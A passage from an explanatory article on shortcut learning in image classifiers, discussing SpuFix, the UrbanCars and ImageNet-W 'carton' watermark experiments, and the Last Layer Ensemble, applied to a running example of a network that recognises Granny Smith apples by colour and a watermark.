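| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 → 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on full ImageNet | 0.910 → 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |

The fix barely lowers accuracy, but it helps much less on the networks people would use. It closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score on the robust network, where the components came from, and only 8% on the ordinary ConvNeXt-L. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on the full ImageNet collection closed over half of the gap. Some of the accuracy that the robust network lost had come from test pictures of pucks and balance beams in which cropping had removed the object and the network had guessed the class from the surroundings.

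SpuFix should work well on the Granny Smith watermark if one of the flagged components responds to it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the watermark adds 4 points, and the class average includes only 0.16 of them. An image of a bell pepper with the watermark would lose the other 3.84.

SpuFix would do almost nothing about the green shortcut. Nearly all the apples are green, so the 5 points that green contributes in that example are part of the class average, which SpuFix doesn't change. SpuFix also keeps negative contributions, so a grey apple would still fall 5 points below the average. The method stops a cue from being enough to produce a label, but it can't help when the cue is missing.

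### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most tests of these remedies involve a single shortcut, but the Granny Smith class has at least two. Li and colleagues used UrbanCars to find out what happens to one cue when training suppresses the other. In the table, the last three columns give the change from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both are of the wrong type for the car:

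| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Equal groups, both cues labelled | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Equal groups, only objects labelled | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Equal groups, only backgrounds labelled | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
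| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix, a common augmentation that pastes a piece of one picture into another, roughly halved the network's dependence on objects but tripled its dependence on backgrounds. Balancing the data by object alone had larger effects in the same directions. Once a hydrant is as common beside trucks as beside hatchbacks, it no longer helps the network tell them apart, but the background still matches the car 95% of the time, so the network relies on the background more.

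In the last column, where both cues misled, balancing by only one of them still did better than standard training, and balancing by background nearly halved the loss. The dependence moved to another cue, but the total harm usually shrank, so the title's comparison with Whac-A-Mole is a little too strong here.

Methods that guess the groups, without anyone labelling them, use an early version of the network to identify its shortcuts. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Depending on when the early version stopped training, these methods corrected the network's reliance on one cue and strengthened its reliance on the other.

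### The "carton" watermark

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, using the carton watermark. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese across the middle, naming a box factory or someone to contact there. None of the 50 validation pictures of cartons has it. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those 50, compared with 76% over all classes.

ImageNet-W is a test set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written several times across every ImageNet validation picture. The writing raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons to 88% but lowered its accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across a range of models, including large ones trained on billions of pictures, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7. CLIP gained 12 to 16 points on cartons without any training on ImageNet, perhaps because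 carton pictures from the web often carry such lettering.

The carton shortcut probably didn't cause most of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. The average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7, so the lettering must have pushed many pictures into other classes or hidden what they showed. The gain on cartons is a more specific measure of the shortcut, although each picture changes it by two points.

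Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at particular shortcuts. The background column shows how many points the network loses when the object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own:

| Last layer trained with | Accuracy | Loss from lettering | Gain on cartons | Loss from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
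| Added lettering | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Changed textures | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

Adding the lettering to random training pictures removed most of the loss it caused, which is further reason to expect that the same remedy would work for the iStockphoto mark. The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is much weaker here than in UrbanCars. The rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three pictures, and the difference between a background loss of 5.2 and 5.3 is negligible. Still, Li and colleagues suggest that changing the textures makes lettering stand out more, which is at least plausible.

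A network that can no longer use green might similarly rely more on the watermark, or on leaves and fruit bowls. Anyone who trains with grey or recoloured apples could check for reliance on the watermark by adding it to other pictures and counting how many the network mislabels as Granny Smiths before and after that training.

### A last layer for each kind of change

Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble to counter several shortcuts at once. It uses one shared network with several last layers. Each type of augmentation has its own last layer, trained only on pictures altered in that way, and another is trained on unaltered pictures. A small additional classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles, and the ensemble weights the layers' scores accordingly.

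This avoids making a single layer handle conflicting changes. When Li and colleagues trained one layer on all the augmentations together, the gain on cartons was 18 points instead of 10, and the background loss was 5.1 instead of 3.8. Averaging the separate layers without the additional classifier was worse still on the lettering, with a loss of 17.8 points. The approach requires knowing the shortcuts in advance and having an augmentation for each.

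*MiMu* (2025) addresses multiple shortcuts in transformers. Its test images contain web addresses or copyright words such as "Original" and "License", which resemble a stock-photo watermark more than the Chinese lettering does.

The ensemble would suit the apple. One last layer could be trained on colour pictures and another on grey ones, which are easy to detect because their three channels are identical. The first layer could still make full use of green in colour photographs, and grey apples would go to the second, which would have been trained without colour. But the layers can only combine what the shared part of the network already extracts, so this would fail if a network as small as SqueezeNet had not learned enough about the shape of an apple. Retraining its last layer on grey copies of the 1,300 apple training pictures and of the pictures from the other classes would show whether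 it had, and would take an afternoon.
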